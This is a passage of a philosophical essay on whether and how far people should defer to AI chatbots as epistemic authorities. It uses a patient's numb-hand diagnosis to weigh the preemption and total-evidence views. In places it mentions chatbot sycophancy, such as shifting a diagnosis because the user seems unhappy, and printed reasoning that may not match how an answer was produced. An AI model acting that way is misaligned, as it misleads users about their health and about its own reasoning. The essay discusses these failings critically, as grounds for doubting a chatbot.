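# Warranted and Unwarranted Deference to AI Systems as Epistemic Authorities

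## What is deference, and can an AI be an epistemic authority?

In epistemology, deference means believing something because a source says it, rather than because one has judged the reasons for it oneself. Most of what people believe about medicine, history or distant countries rests on deference. An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than a given person to find the truth in some domain. Philosophers have long asked when such a source deserves belief, how someone without training could recognise one, and how deferring affects a person's own judgment. Until recently, these sources were people and the books and instruments they made. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now answer questions that people used to bring to doctors, lawyers and teachers, and many users cannot check the answers. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies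 how people depend on one another for knowledge, has therefore begun to examine AI systems as a new kind of adviser.

Suppose a patient without medical training has woken every night for three weeks with a numb thumb, index finger and middle finger. She describes this to a chatbot, which answers that she most likely has carpal tunnel syndrome, a compression of the median nerve at the wrist. She has never heard of the median nerve and does not know how a doctor would examine a wrist. Looking the condition up would only give her another source she cannot check. She defers to the chatbot by believing its answer anyway.

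She might, for instance, have been persuaded by an argument. Suppose the chatbot goes on to explain that the median nerve serves the thumb, index and middle fingers, that a different nerve serves the little finger, and that her little finger feels normal. She can follow this and infer the diagnosis from the anatomy herself, but she still takes the anatomy on the chatbot's word. Most real cases mix reasoning and deference in this way. A rough test for separating them is to ask what she would still believe if she learned that the chatbot had made everything up. She would still understand that the symptoms would fit such an anatomy, but she would no longer believe the diagnosis.

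Using a tool is closer to deference. Someone who sees a thermometer read 39°C relies on it, but she knows what temperature is and concludes for herself that she has a fever, whereas a chatbot gives her the conclusion. The distinction between instruments and authorities is not sharp. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the field, allows that people also speak of instruments, theories and traditions as having authority, though he takes the authority of persons to be more fundamental because persons produce the rest. Human experts can also serve as instruments. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* notes that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. For example, a patient who sees her doctor frown at a scan and infers that something is wrong is using the frown much as she would use a thermometer reading.

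Obedience is even less like deference. Jäger cites the philosopher Benjamin McMyler's observation that a person can obey a practical authority without trusting it to command the right action, but cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting it for the truth. The patient can wear a wrist splint because her employer insists, even if she thinks the diagnosis is nonsense, but she cannot believe the diagnosis because the chatbot gave it if she thinks it was only a guess.

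### Experts and authorities

In everyday speech, people use "expert" and "authority" interchangeably, and much of the disagreement over AI comes from conflating the two. The most influential definition of an expert is Alvin Goldman's. In its 2018 version, someone is an expert in a domain if she has more true beliefs about it than most people, fewer false ones, and a very substantial absolute number of true ones. The last condition sets a threshold, so someone who knows only a little neurology is not an expert in it, even if everyone else in her village knows none.

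Grundmann shows in *Experts* that the clause about false beliefs causes trouble. People with no interest in neurology hold hardly any beliefs about it, and so hardly any false ones, while a neurologist holds thousands and may well have more false ones. Requiring a high ratio of true to false beliefs does not solve the problem, because someone who suspends judgment on nearly everything can have a perfect ratio and be no use to anyone. An expert must also be able to answer many questions reliably, including new ones. The standard for expertise changes over time, within limits. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the universe, was an expert astronomer in his day but would not be one now. The phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert, however far ahead of other phrenologists he was, because nobody can competently read personality from the shape of a skull.

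Epistemic authority is a relation. On Jäger's objective definition, A is an epistemic authority for a person S, in a domain D, at a time t and relative to an epistemic good G (such as true belief or understanding), if A is in a substantially more advanced position than S for acquiring G. Because the advantage must be substantial, a source that is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for somebody who is right 78% of the time. Authority can also be lost over time. If a doctor whose advice used to be sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. The time index matters more than usual with a chatbot, since a developer can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name. In a fuller version, Jäger adds that the authority must be able and prepared to help S reach S's own epistemic goals, and must have this ability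 because of its more advanced position.

Authority does not require expertise. Jäger borrows Michel Croce's example of a grandmother who explains to her grandchild how fish breathe. She is an authority for the grandchild even though she is not an ichthyologist. Similarly, most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children without knowing more algebra than other adults. Expertise also does not guarantee authority. A brilliant neurologist who cannot or will not explain anything fails the functional condition for her patients. Even one who explains a great deal is not an authority for an equally good colleague.

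Whether an AI system is an epistemic authority depends on the person and the subject. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot names the right condition in 85 of 100 cases like a patient's, while the patient would be right in 30 and her neurologist in 88. The chatbot may then be an authority for the patient, but it cannot be one for the neurologist.

Accounts of authority can also be subjective or objective. On a subjective account, A is an authority for S if S *believes* A to be in a much better position. On an objective account, A must actually be in one. Jäger prefers a combination, the recognised authority, whom S believes to be superior and who really is. On a subjective account, two people can be each other's authorities on the same matters if each overrates the other. This is impossible on an objective account, because they cannot each be far ahead of the other.

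Subjective accounts are good at explaining why people follow a guru, but they are a poor test of whether an AI is an authority. On these accounts, a chatbot would be an authority for exactly those users who trust it, regardless of how well it performs. Jäger remarks that believers in conspiracy theories typically misidentify their authorities, which makes sense only if there is a fact about who is an authority that they can get wrong. So for AI, we should ask whether a system is objectively an authority.

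Jäger divides the field into four questions: what constitutes epistemic authority, how people who lack it can identify those who have it, what it involves to defer rationally (that is, to give an authority's view the special weight it deserves), and which epistemic goods an authority can pass on and by what means. On the last question, an authority may pass on a true belief without passing on understanding. A patient, for example, may be able to name the condition affecting her hand but not to say what would count against the diagnosis. Jäger points out that school teachers and professors usually want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, not to replace those reasons with the teacher's verdict. A "Socratic" authority could help pupils do this without knowing the answer. The dispute over AI is nominally about the first question, though the people arguing it often move into the others.

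### The case for AI authorities

A short argument seems to show that LLMs are not epistemic authorities. Its premises are that an authority knows or understands far more about a domain than a novice does, that knowing and understanding require beliefs, and that LLMs have no beliefs. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives roughly this version of the argument and says that Rico Hauswald, a philosopher who works on epistemic authority, was responding to it in an article earlier that year.

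Hauswald noticed that the relation between a user and an LLM has much the same structure as the relation between a novice and a human authority, whether or not LLMs have beliefs. He saw three possible responses: deny that LLMs are epistemic authorities, credit them with mental states, or change the account of authority. The second has some supporters but is hard to defend. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that LLMs form beliefs or models of the world. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on how social epistemology should handle AI, thinks it reasonable to presume for now that LLMs lack mental states, but notes that some philosophers are more optimistic.

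Hauswald took the third way, arguing that people already defer to things that have no beliefs. On his definition, which Mizrahi quotes, a user defers to an LLM by treating its outputs as indicators of truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this insofar as they are reliably related to the facts. The patient's chatbot can meet this standard if it is right about wrists often enough, even if it has no opinion about hers.

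Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject any account that requires an authority to have beliefs. A critic will not grant that starting point. Everybody agrees that people *treat* chatbots as authorities, but the dispute is over whether they are right to do so. Lange's other grounds vary in strength. Some systems make fewer false positives and false negatives than human specialists, which bears directly on whether they are in a superior position. Their workings are also opaque to laypeople, as an expert's reasoning often is, but this resemblance does not qualify them as authorities, since fortune-tellers' methods are opaque too.

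Lange also concedes that few current systems will easily qualify. A system must show sustained accuracy in its domain, have some mechanism for ongoing checks on its reliability, and give users the means to notice when something has gone wrong. In his view, narrow medical-imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close. The last two conditions concern whether anyone can tell how good the system is, which in Jäger's scheme is the question of identification. An excellent system that nobody had audited would be an objective authority, but nobody could responsibly recognise it as one. Improving the models is therefore not enough to meet Lange's conditions unless somebody also builds the checks.

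If reliability is enough for authority, many things besides AI qualify. Bell objects that on Hauswald's definition a tree's rings are an epistemic authority on its age, since they indicate it well enough to settle what one should believe. Bell calls this clearly unacceptable because it reduces authority to mere reliability. The objection works against the definition as it stands, but the definition can be repaired using the material on experts. An expert can take on many questions, including new ones, while tree rings settle only one, and Jäger's functional condition requires an authority to serve the particular needs of the person asking. A chatbot that responds to this patient's question about her fingers, and then to her follow-up about typing, has both features to some degree, and neither obviously requires a belief. (Whether a machine can be "prepared" to help, as Jäger puts it, depends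 on whether the word implies intention.) The repair has an odd consequence for Lange, though. An imaging system that only flags tumours on scans is much more like a tree ring than a chatbot is, so the systems with the best-tested accuracy look least like authorities in the richer sense.

### Understanding, indifference and blame

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that predictive accuracy, however high, is not the kind of thing that can ground expertise. They work from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise by the knower's intellectual abilities. On their view, expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and abilities that these systems do not manifest. But when a person successfully appropriates an AI system, the two form a hybrid agent that may be both an expert and an authority. They hold that talk of trust,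 and of an obligation to rely on superior judgment, properly applies to this hybrid agent.

Grundmann offers the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a counterexample to the claim that expertise requires understanding. Ramanujan grasped the correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann takes him to have been an expert who did not understand why his solutions were correct, and thinks lay mathematicians should clearly have deferred to him. The example is good but not decisive, because it equates understanding mathematics with being able to prove things. A defender of the virtue account could reply that someone who sees so many deep connections must understand something, even without proofs, and that Ramanujan's insight was a clear case of an intellectual ability.

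Another of Grundmann's cases supports the critics of AI, but only against some AI outputs. Max knows no mathematics, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any question Max asks him. Max's answers are therefore almost always true, yet he is not an expert. Grundmann concludes that an expert's competence must rest on evidence she possesses and her own skill in reasoning from it. An LLM is in Max's position when it only reproduces what neurologists have written, but not when it works out a case nobody has described, because then nobody else has supplied the answer.

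Max's neighbour has a question about prime numbers and no mathematician friend. She asks Max, Max asks Andrew, and she gets the right answer. Max is in a substantially better position than she is to get the truth, and he is willing to help, so, like the grandmother, he is an authority for her without being an expert. Even if the argument from understanding shows that AI is not an expert, AI could still be an authority of this kind. Majszak and Sartori (2026) make a similar point in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, replying to another critic. They say the analogy between AI and human experts was meant to show only that AI is a potential source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a "scientific instrument" and an "expert". Ferrario and his co-authors may partly agree, since they allow AI a "weak authority" in certain contexts, according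 to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice on their article.

Their hybrid fits a neurologist working with a diagnostic system much better than it fits the patient at home, who is the one with the problem but brings no medical ability to the partnership. Unless "successful appropriation" requires very little, the patient and her chatbot do not together make an expert.

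Mizrahi has two arguments that do not depend on understanding. The first draws on a claim in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), which uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Mizrahi argues that if LLMs are bullshit machines in this sense, they do not merit the epistemic respect owed to an authority. Hauswald replied early in 2026 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, using the title to ask why there should not be *reliable* bullshit machines. The question is fair, since people rely on thermometers even though they have no regard for truth either.

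Still, indifference to truth in a person is worrying because such a person will say false things whenever they are convenient. A machine with no attitudes can behave similarly. If training rewards answers that users like, the system will be accurate only where accuracy pleases users, and a test that includes only questions of that kind will not reveal the problem. Bell lists the sycophancy of LLMs, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the features that bear on whether relying on them is justified. Read this way, Mizrahi's premise is a possible defeater, information that weakens the grounds for trusting a source. It gives the patient a reason to ask what keeps the chatbot's answers accurate in untested cases, though it does not show that nothing does.

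Mizrahi's second argument is that LLMs cannot take responsibility for their outputs or be held accountable for them, and so cannot be authorities worthy of respect. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) defends a stronger thesis, that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Suppose a hospital licenses the patient's chatbot and formally accepts responsibility for its diagnoses from Monday. The answer she gets on Monday is identical to the one she would have got on Sunday, and exactly as likely to be true. But the hospital now owes her an explanation, and perhaps compensation, if the answer is wrong, and it has a motive to monitor the system and fix it. The compensation matters a great deal to her, but it is not evidence about what is wrong with her hand. The motive is indirect evidence that the system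 is reliable, and good evidence where nothing better is available.

Critics writing about medicine object for a different reason. They argue that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, which is used to find empirically grounded causes. Medical AI uses another method and offers statistically accurate correlations. They conclude that as long as medicine aims to find causes, AI should be one of the doctor's tools, subject to the authority of medical practice.

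The strength of this objection depends on what the patient wants to know. A correlation between patterns of numbness and later nerve tests may be enough to tell her which condition she has, but relying on correlations can badly mislead her about treatment. For example, if doctors give splints to the worst cases, patients with splints may fare worse in the records than patients without them. A system that had learned only that correlation would advise her against a splint. The critics are right about that kind of question and system, but their argument is weaker when a chatbot draws on a medical literature full of causal findings, since it can then report a cause that somebody else established, as Max reports Andrew's theorems. Doctors themselves used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, though they could see that it was the drugs that put patients to sleep.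 Jäger's definition can accommodate the objection, since a system could be an authority for this patient on diagnosis but not on treatment, or with respect to true belief but not understanding.

### If AI does not get the title

Even if the critics are right that no AI system is ever an epistemic authority in the strict sense, the patient still has to decide what to believe about her hand. In the invented example, the chatbot is right in 85 cases of 100 and she is right in 30. If she knew those figures and had nothing else to go on, preferring her own guess would still be a strange way to pursue the truth.

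Bell objects to Hauswald that when two AI systems disagree and the user knows nothing of the subject, a better definition of "authority" does not tell her which to trust. The objection applies equally to Hauswald's opponents. Bell suspects that philosophers built the concept of epistemic authority for their own theoretical purposes, so none of the rival definitions need be the true one, and proposes reasoning about AI advisers as if they were human, except where a difference between AI and human advisers bears on the question. That seems right for most purposes. Jäger's second question, how to identify an authority, still needs an answer, because the patient does not in fact know the figures and needs evidence of them that she can assess, such as a track record or the agreement of other sources. The third question also remains, whether an answer from a better-placed source should replace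 her own reasons or be added to them. Lange's conditions for withdrawing deference would apply just as well to a mere instrument.

If the chatbot is not an epistemic authority, the patient can expect less from it beyond a true answer. She has no one to resent if the diagnosis was careless, and respect, in Mizrahi's sense, may be out of place. The fourth question changes too if Ferrario and his co-authors are right, since a source without understanding may have less to offer than a good teacher when she wants to see *why* her hand goes numb.

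She also has a little relevant knowledge of her own. Her neck has hurt since a fall in the spring, which she did not think to mention, and she half remembers a cousin whose numb hand turned out to come from the neck. Whichever definition we use, she still has to decide whether to set this knowledge aside because the chatbot does so much better than she does, or count it as evidence against the diagnosis.

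## Should an authority's answer replace your own reasons?

Philosophers have two main answers to the patient's question about her neck. On the total evidence view, the chatbot's diagnosis is a weighty reason, and she should combine it with whatever else she knows. On the preemption view, a real authority's answer replaces her own reasons. She still remembers them, but they no longer count towards what she should believe about her hand.

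Preemption began as an idea about law and politics. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authorities serve people by issuing directives that reflect the reasons people already have, and that people should follow the directive instead of weighing those reasons again. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be late for work and may dread a fine, but if she treats the law as an authority, she does not weigh these reasons to decide whether to stop.

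Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. According to her preemption thesis, an authority's belief that p is a reason for me to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant ...". She allows that an authority may be an object or even a strategy, so the thesis is not limited to people.

The parallel with law is imperfect. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, points out that a law requiring everyone to drive on the left gives drivers a reason they would otherwise lack. An epistemic authority can pass on good reasons but cannot create them. If the chatbot has no good grounds for naming carpal tunnel syndrome, its answer gives the patient only a misleading reason. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, adds that people issue orders to give others reasons, but do not hold beliefs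 for that purpose. He thinks that telling somebody something is a better parallel to commanding than merely believing it. This parallel could apply to a chatbot, since it tells its users things whether or not it believes them.

According to Zagzebski, either of two conscientious judgments can justify me in treating someone as an authority. The first is that I am more likely to gain a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out myself. The second is that a belief I take from the authority is more likely to survive my later reflection than one I reach alone. A judgment is conscientious if I make it by using my faculties as well as I can to get the truth.

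But doing better than the patient's own guesses is not enough. Keren imagines Al, who will very probably get a question wrong if he works it out himself, and is only slightly less likely to get it wrong if he believes Sue, a second-year student. Al should admit that he does not know the answer rather than believe Sue. Zagzebski concedes that her first condition needs to be qualified for such cases. A patient who was right about 30 hands in 100 would be in Al's position if she consulted a chatbot that was right about 35.

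### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's main argument, which she takes from Raz, is about track records. Suppose the patient forms her own opinions on a series of medical questions, then gives the chatbot's answers some extra weight because it is right more often than she is. When she ends up accepting the chatbot's answer, she is wrong as often as it is, but when she sticks with her own, she is wrong as often as she would have been without it, which is more often than the chatbot is. Her overall record is therefore worse than the chatbot's, and she can match it only by accepting the chatbot's answer every time.

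Zagzebski also cites experiments, which Lackey describes, in which subjects predict whether the next flash of light will be green or red, and 75% of the flashes are green. Rats choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green in about three-quarters of the trials. If they spread those guesses at random, they will be right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that people could do as well as the rats without replacing any of their reasons, by treating the authority's word as so strong that it always outweighs everything else. This works if we think of belief as all or nothing. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel answers a later version of the objection using credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. If the patient gives any weight to the evidence from her neck, her credence must move at least slightly away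 from the authority's. To match the authority exactly, she would have to give that evidence no weight, which is preemption.

Keren accepts preemption but thinks this argument for it fails. Raz's original example was about whether to sell some shares or keep them, but a patient deciding whether to believe something can also suspend judgement. If she does so in some cases where she and the chatbot disagree, she can make fewer mistakes than the chatbot. She will also have fewer true beliefs, so whether this is a good policy depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to be undecided.

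Lackey suggests other policies that would do better than the rats, such as following the authority unless one is certain it is wrong. Hexsel objects that laypeople are often certain but mistaken, and that their certainty often comes from knowing little about the subject. Such a policy helps only if the patient is right more often than the chatbot in the cases where she overrides it, and her certainty does not guarantee that.

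Raz's argument also assumes that "there is no other relevant information available". But the patient knows about her fall. A record compiled from people who described their symptoms to a chatbot does not settle what she should do when she has information about her own case that the chatbot lacks.

### Evidence that the authority has already weighed

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann's defence of preemption handles this better. They argue that learning what an authority believes defeats one's own evidence. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann explains the mechanism with the example of Fred, who sees some widgets that look red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but Fred's impressions no longer support that belief, and looking again will not help. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater.

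An expert's opinion is supposed to make a layperson's own evidence redundant. Suppose a neurologist has heard everything the patient knows and is 80% confident that she has carpal tunnel syndrome. The patient takes the fact that her little finger feels normal as strong evidence for the diagnosis, so she raises her own confidence to 85%. But the neurologist already knew about the finger and has probably weighed it better than the patient can. The extra five percentage points either count the finger twice or replace the neurologist's weighing with one that is probably worse. The patient should therefore give the finger no additional weight, because doing so would move her away from 80%, which she has reason to think is the better response to the evidence.

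As Hexsel states the thesis, an authority's view screens off a piece of evidence only if the evidence belongs to the authority's domain and the layperson has no reason to believe the authority ignored it. Grundmann also requires that the layperson have no reason to think that different responses to the same evidence could be equally rational.

Under these limits, the patient may keep only one of her two doubts. Her cousin's numb hand shows only that a neck problem can make a hand go numb. Any source that has learned from the medical literature already has that information, so her cousin's case should not change her mind. But she never told the chatbot about her own sore neck, so she knows it cannot have taken that into account. Even on the preemption view, she may count her sore neck against the diagnosis.

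Grundmann regards such cases as atypical, because experts have usually considered whatever a layperson could bring up. This is plausible in his example of a pupil who learns from her teacher that Einstein rejected absolute simultaneity. Her contrary evidence is everyday experience, which Einstein had too. It is much less plausible for a chatbot whose only information about a patient is what she has typed. The chatbot may have been trained on more neurology than her doctor has learned, but unlike the doctor, it has not seen her wince when she turns her head. Its answer will usually preempt her general ideas about medicine, but often not the facts of her own case.

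She can also simply tell it about her neck. A chatbot will take new evidence at almost no cost, and once it has, she loses her main ground for treating the neck separately. (She needs the chatbot to respond to the neck itself, though. If it changes its diagnosis because she seems unhappy with the first one, she has gained nothing.)

### When the authority lacks your reasons, or shares them

Jäger objects that authorities are not omniscient, and the limits on preemption bear on this objection. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to point B. His instructor called this nonsense, said that 5,500 feet was enough, told him to fly through C and D, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed. Jäger suspects that the trainee's reasons were good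 and that the instructor did not know them.

Constantin and Grundmann reply that when a layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's for settling a question, the question falls outside the authority's domain. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. He can trust his eyes, because the astronomer's are no better. Grundmann similarly argues that a doctor with a brain scan cannot overrule a patient about whether she is in pain, since the patient knows this by a method the doctor lacks. Jäger objects that, by the reasoning in the comet example, the astronomer would lose her authority even when her prediction is correct, because a layperson who looks up and sees the comet has also used a method as good as hers.

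This is less odd than Jäger suggests. The astronomer is still an authority on when comets return, just not on whether one is visible now, which anybody can check. But this reply does not help Bocheński, who had used his instructor's own methods and was presumably worse at them. The limit on which evidence he must ignore might help him. If he had seen a storm warning that the instructor had missed, preemption would let him use it. If he had only the instructor's silence to go on, he was right to follow, since someone who knows a route by heart will not always stop to explain it.

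Preemption looks stranger when the authority and the layperson agree. Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger reports, compares two situations. In one, a person has only the authority's word, *a*, for a conclusion *p*. In the other, she has *a* and also a separate reason *r* for *p*, where *a* and *r* are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely. Dormandy argues that *p* is more probable in the second situation:

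Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*)

On the preemption view, however, *r* adds nothing. Jäger had already criticised Zagzebski's approach as "Hobbesian" in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015).

Preemptionists answer that the authority has probably used *r* already, so adding it would count it twice. Jäger disagrees, arguing that someone who learns that an authority believes *p* partly because of *r* has learned something beyond *r*. That is true, but the new information is that an expert finds *r* convincing. This is part of what makes the expert's word worth having, and it does not justify counting *r* itself a second time.

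Dormandy's inequality is most convincing when the authority did not have *r*. Suppose a nerve test last year pointed to the patient's wrist, and she forgot to mention it. If the chatbot names the same condition from her symptoms alone, she should be more confident than she would be with either source by itself. If she had typed the test result into the chat, she should not count it again. Grundmann defends preemption even when the layperson and the expert agree, arguing that relying on the expert is safer because the layperson may have reached the right answer by luck. This is a good reason to rely on the expert, but it does not show that an unshared nerve test is worthless.

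### Bad authorities and absurd advice

Zagzebski's conditions depend on what a person conscientiously judges, and Lackey thinks this makes them too easy to meet. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may judge, as carefully as she can, that her community's teachings will survive her reflection better than anything she works out alone. She is probably right, since the community taught her how to reflect. Under preemption, she should then set aside any evidence she has against those teachings.

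Jäger replies that this is a problem only for subjective accounts of authority. On an objective account, racist leaders are not authorities, so the thesis does not apply to them. This defends the thesis but, as Jäger recognises, gives little help to the woman in the community, because she cannot tell that her leaders are not authorities. Lackey thinks experts are advisers whose word we should always weigh with the rest of our evidence. This view would help the woman somewhat, since any contrary evidence she had would still count, but not much if the community had also supplied most of her evidence.

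Real authorities can also say absurd things. In Zagzebski's example, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour for life. Zagzebski thinks the patient can reject the doctor's authority because she trusts her belief that this is too many pills more than she trusts her judgement of the doctor. Lackey objects that a person who checks an authority's statements against her background knowledge before accepting them is weighing evidence, which preemption was supposed to rule out. Grundmann, who also defends preemption, rejects Zagzebski's answer too, because if the doctor's word has left the patient's own medical reasons with no weight, she cannot then use them to reject the doctor's authority.

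He solves this by limiting preemption to reasons within the authority's domain. The patient can still ask what other experts think, look for contradictions, and draw on other disciplines. She would have heard of prescriptions for 4,000 pills an hour if doctors wrote them, so this doctor is probably alone in prescribing that dose. If a calculator displays "2 + 2 = 5", she can appeal to what every textbook says.

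Such checks are not always available. Grundmann admits that in an isolated community with no access to other doctors or medical research, it would be rational for the patient to believe that she should take the pills. He does suggest that high stakes might require a second opinion before she believes or acts on this, but she has no way to get one.

Many readers will take that as a refutation. Grundmann replies that when experts talk to laypeople, how absurd a claim seems is a poor guide to whether it is false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that does not hide it and offers her a switch. Switching raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but Grundmann cites studies in which 85% of people refuse. If people could reject an expert whenever the expert seemed obviously wrong,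 most of them would keep the wrong answer here. This is a strong argument against letting a sense of absurdity decide the matter, but a weaker one for giving that sense no weight at all, especially when a mistake would mean taking 4,000 pills an hour.

### Giving up good grounds

Jäger and Dormandy also object that preemption separates beliefs from good grounds. If the patient already believed, on good evidence, that her wrist was to blame, and the chatbot then agreed, preemption would require her to base her belief on the chatbot alone. Lackey argues that someone who follows an authority preemptively has little reason to look for further evidence or to think about the evidence she already has. If she later discovers that the authority was unreliable, she may have nothing to fall back on. A user who has taken hundreds of beliefs from one chatbot would then need to find new grounds for many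 of them.

Keren replies that to trust someone is to treat her trustworthiness as a reason not to take precautions against being let down. Parents who fill the house with cameras before the babysitter arrives do not trust her. Similarly, he argues, someone who keeps weighing all her own evidence as a precaution does not trust the speaker for the truth. Jäger answers that this shows at most what trust involves, and leaves open whether trusting is rational. He adds that trust comes in degrees, so a person can relax her precautions without giving them up completely.

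Jäger's reply is even stronger for chatbots, because a patient who checks a chatbot's answer need not worry about wronging it, whereas a babysitter may reasonably feel insulted by the cameras. If checking means the patient does not trust the chatbot in Keren's sense, she can do without that kind of trust and rely on the chatbot as far as her evidence allows.

Defenders and moderate critics of preemption partly agree. Moderate critics, including Jäger, accept that preemption may be appropriate when a person is completely clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable. Grundmann, who defends preemption, lets people keep reasons that the authority has not considered. The two sides still disagree about a person who is not clueless but whose reasons the authority has already considered.

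### Lange's rule for AI

Lange extends the dispute to AI systems. He uses the term *AI Preemptionism* for the view that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a conclusion. He sees its appeal, since some systems in narrow domains lack human biases and do not get tired, but he rejects it because he thinks AI makes three of the objections worse.

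The first concerns reasons that the authority lacks. Lange expects users to assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account, even when it has not, and he thinks people notice the fallibility of human experts more easily. If he is right, users will often apply preemption where Constantin and Grundmann's argument does not support it. However, Lange argues that people behave this way without measuring whether they do.

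His second point is about bad communities. AI systems can shape what people see and read, often without their noticing, and Lange thinks these systems lack clear signs of failure. People can notice when a human authority is incoherent or falls short of the field's standards, but AI systems, he writes, "do not exhibit hesitation, self-doubt, or accessible reasoning processes". Opacity also makes the loss of good grounds worse. A doctor who defers to a diagnostic system without knowing which features it relied on gives up her own medical reasoning and has no other reasoning to replace it.

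Lange proposes instead that we defer by default, but withhold or revisit deference under any of four conditions. All four have counterparts in the kind of preemption Grundmann defends.

| Lange's condition | An example for the patient | Counterpart in Grundmann's account |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the system's validated domain | Researchers validated the system on hands, and she asks about her knee | An expert preempts reasons only within the expert's own domain |
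| Unreliability: evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | She learns that the system often misses neck injuries | Independent evidence against a source can defeat its authority |
| Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees | Her neurologist blames her neck | Other experts' views count as social evidence |
| Novel evidence: she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | She has a sore neck that she never mentioned | Reasons that the expert does not share keep their weight |

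The third condition answers a problem that Lackey raises for Zagzebski. If two authorities contradict each other and each one's word screens off all the patient's other evidence, she has no basis for choosing between them. Lange's rule suspends the default in that situation, so she can use her other evidence again.

Lange's rule is better described as preemption with defeaters than as a total evidence view, which is what he calls it. Suppose none of the four conditions holds. The patient has told the chatbot everything, nobody comparable disagrees with it, and it has a clean record on such questions, but she still thinks her symptoms fit a neck problem better. Lange defines total evidence deference as treating the output as a contributory reason and integrating it with one's own reasons. On that definition, her reading of the symptoms should lower her confidence in the diagnosis at least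 a little. But under his rule, she should defer, just as a preemptionist would say.

Lange could avoid this by saying that to "defer" is only to give the output a great deal of weight. He sometimes suggests this, as when he says that users should integrate outputs into their reasoning. But the rule would then no longer settle the ordinary case, because the patient would still need to know how much weight to give the output.

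The advantages he claims for the view do not decide the matter either. He argues that it keeps human experts in practice, gives an epistemic reason for human oversight, and explains why distrust of some systems is rational. All three come from having to watch for defeaters, which a preemptionist who accepts defeaters must also do.

The classification matters because preemption with exceptions has its own problems. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that some qualified versions cannot explain how laypeople could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule seems open to this objection. Once the patient has told the chatbot about her sore neck, that symptom is no longer novel evidence, so if the chatbot repeats its diagnosis and nothing else has changed, she has to defer. That is the right result if the chatbot weighs sore necks much better than she can. But if it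 has visibly ignored much of what she typed, she has evidence that it is unreliable and can go on disagreeing under the second condition.

### Systems that display their reasoning

Many current chatbots do not fit Lange's description of AI, which suits an imaging system that returns only a label. They can print their reasoning step by step, including alternatives they rejected, and indicate when an answer is uncertain. The patient can also ask the chatbot why it gave its answer, as often as she likes, so she can get much more explanation than Bocheński's instructor offered him.

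This weakens the strongest form of the complaint about lost grounds. If the chatbot explains which nerve serves which finger, the patient gets reasons to replace the ones she set aside. Printed reasoning can also help her apply Lange's fourth condition. If the chatbot never mentions necks, she has some reason to suspect that its answer doesn't take them into account. This inference is tentative because the printed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

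The complaint about missing signs of failure needs qualifying, because hesitation is useful only if it is more common when the answer is wrong. A chatbot that adds "I may be mistaken" to every reply does not help the patient decide which replies to doubt. An explanation can also reassure people who cannot assess it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people may trust an AI system simply because it appears to explain itself, even when the explanation is random and unrelated to the output. If that is right, the patient may find it harder to doubt a chatbot that shows its reasoning than one that only names a condition, because reading the reasoning may feel to her like checking the answer.

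## How much weight should an AI's answer get?

We can test the track-record argument with numbers. Suppose the patient's trouble comes from either her wrist or her neck, and that the two are equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. Whichever answer is true, the chatbot gets such questions right 90% of the time and she gets them right 70% of the time. (These figures are also invented, and are higher than the earlier ones because a question with only two answers is easier.) Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that once we fix the true answer, whether she is wrong has no bearing on whether the chatbot is.

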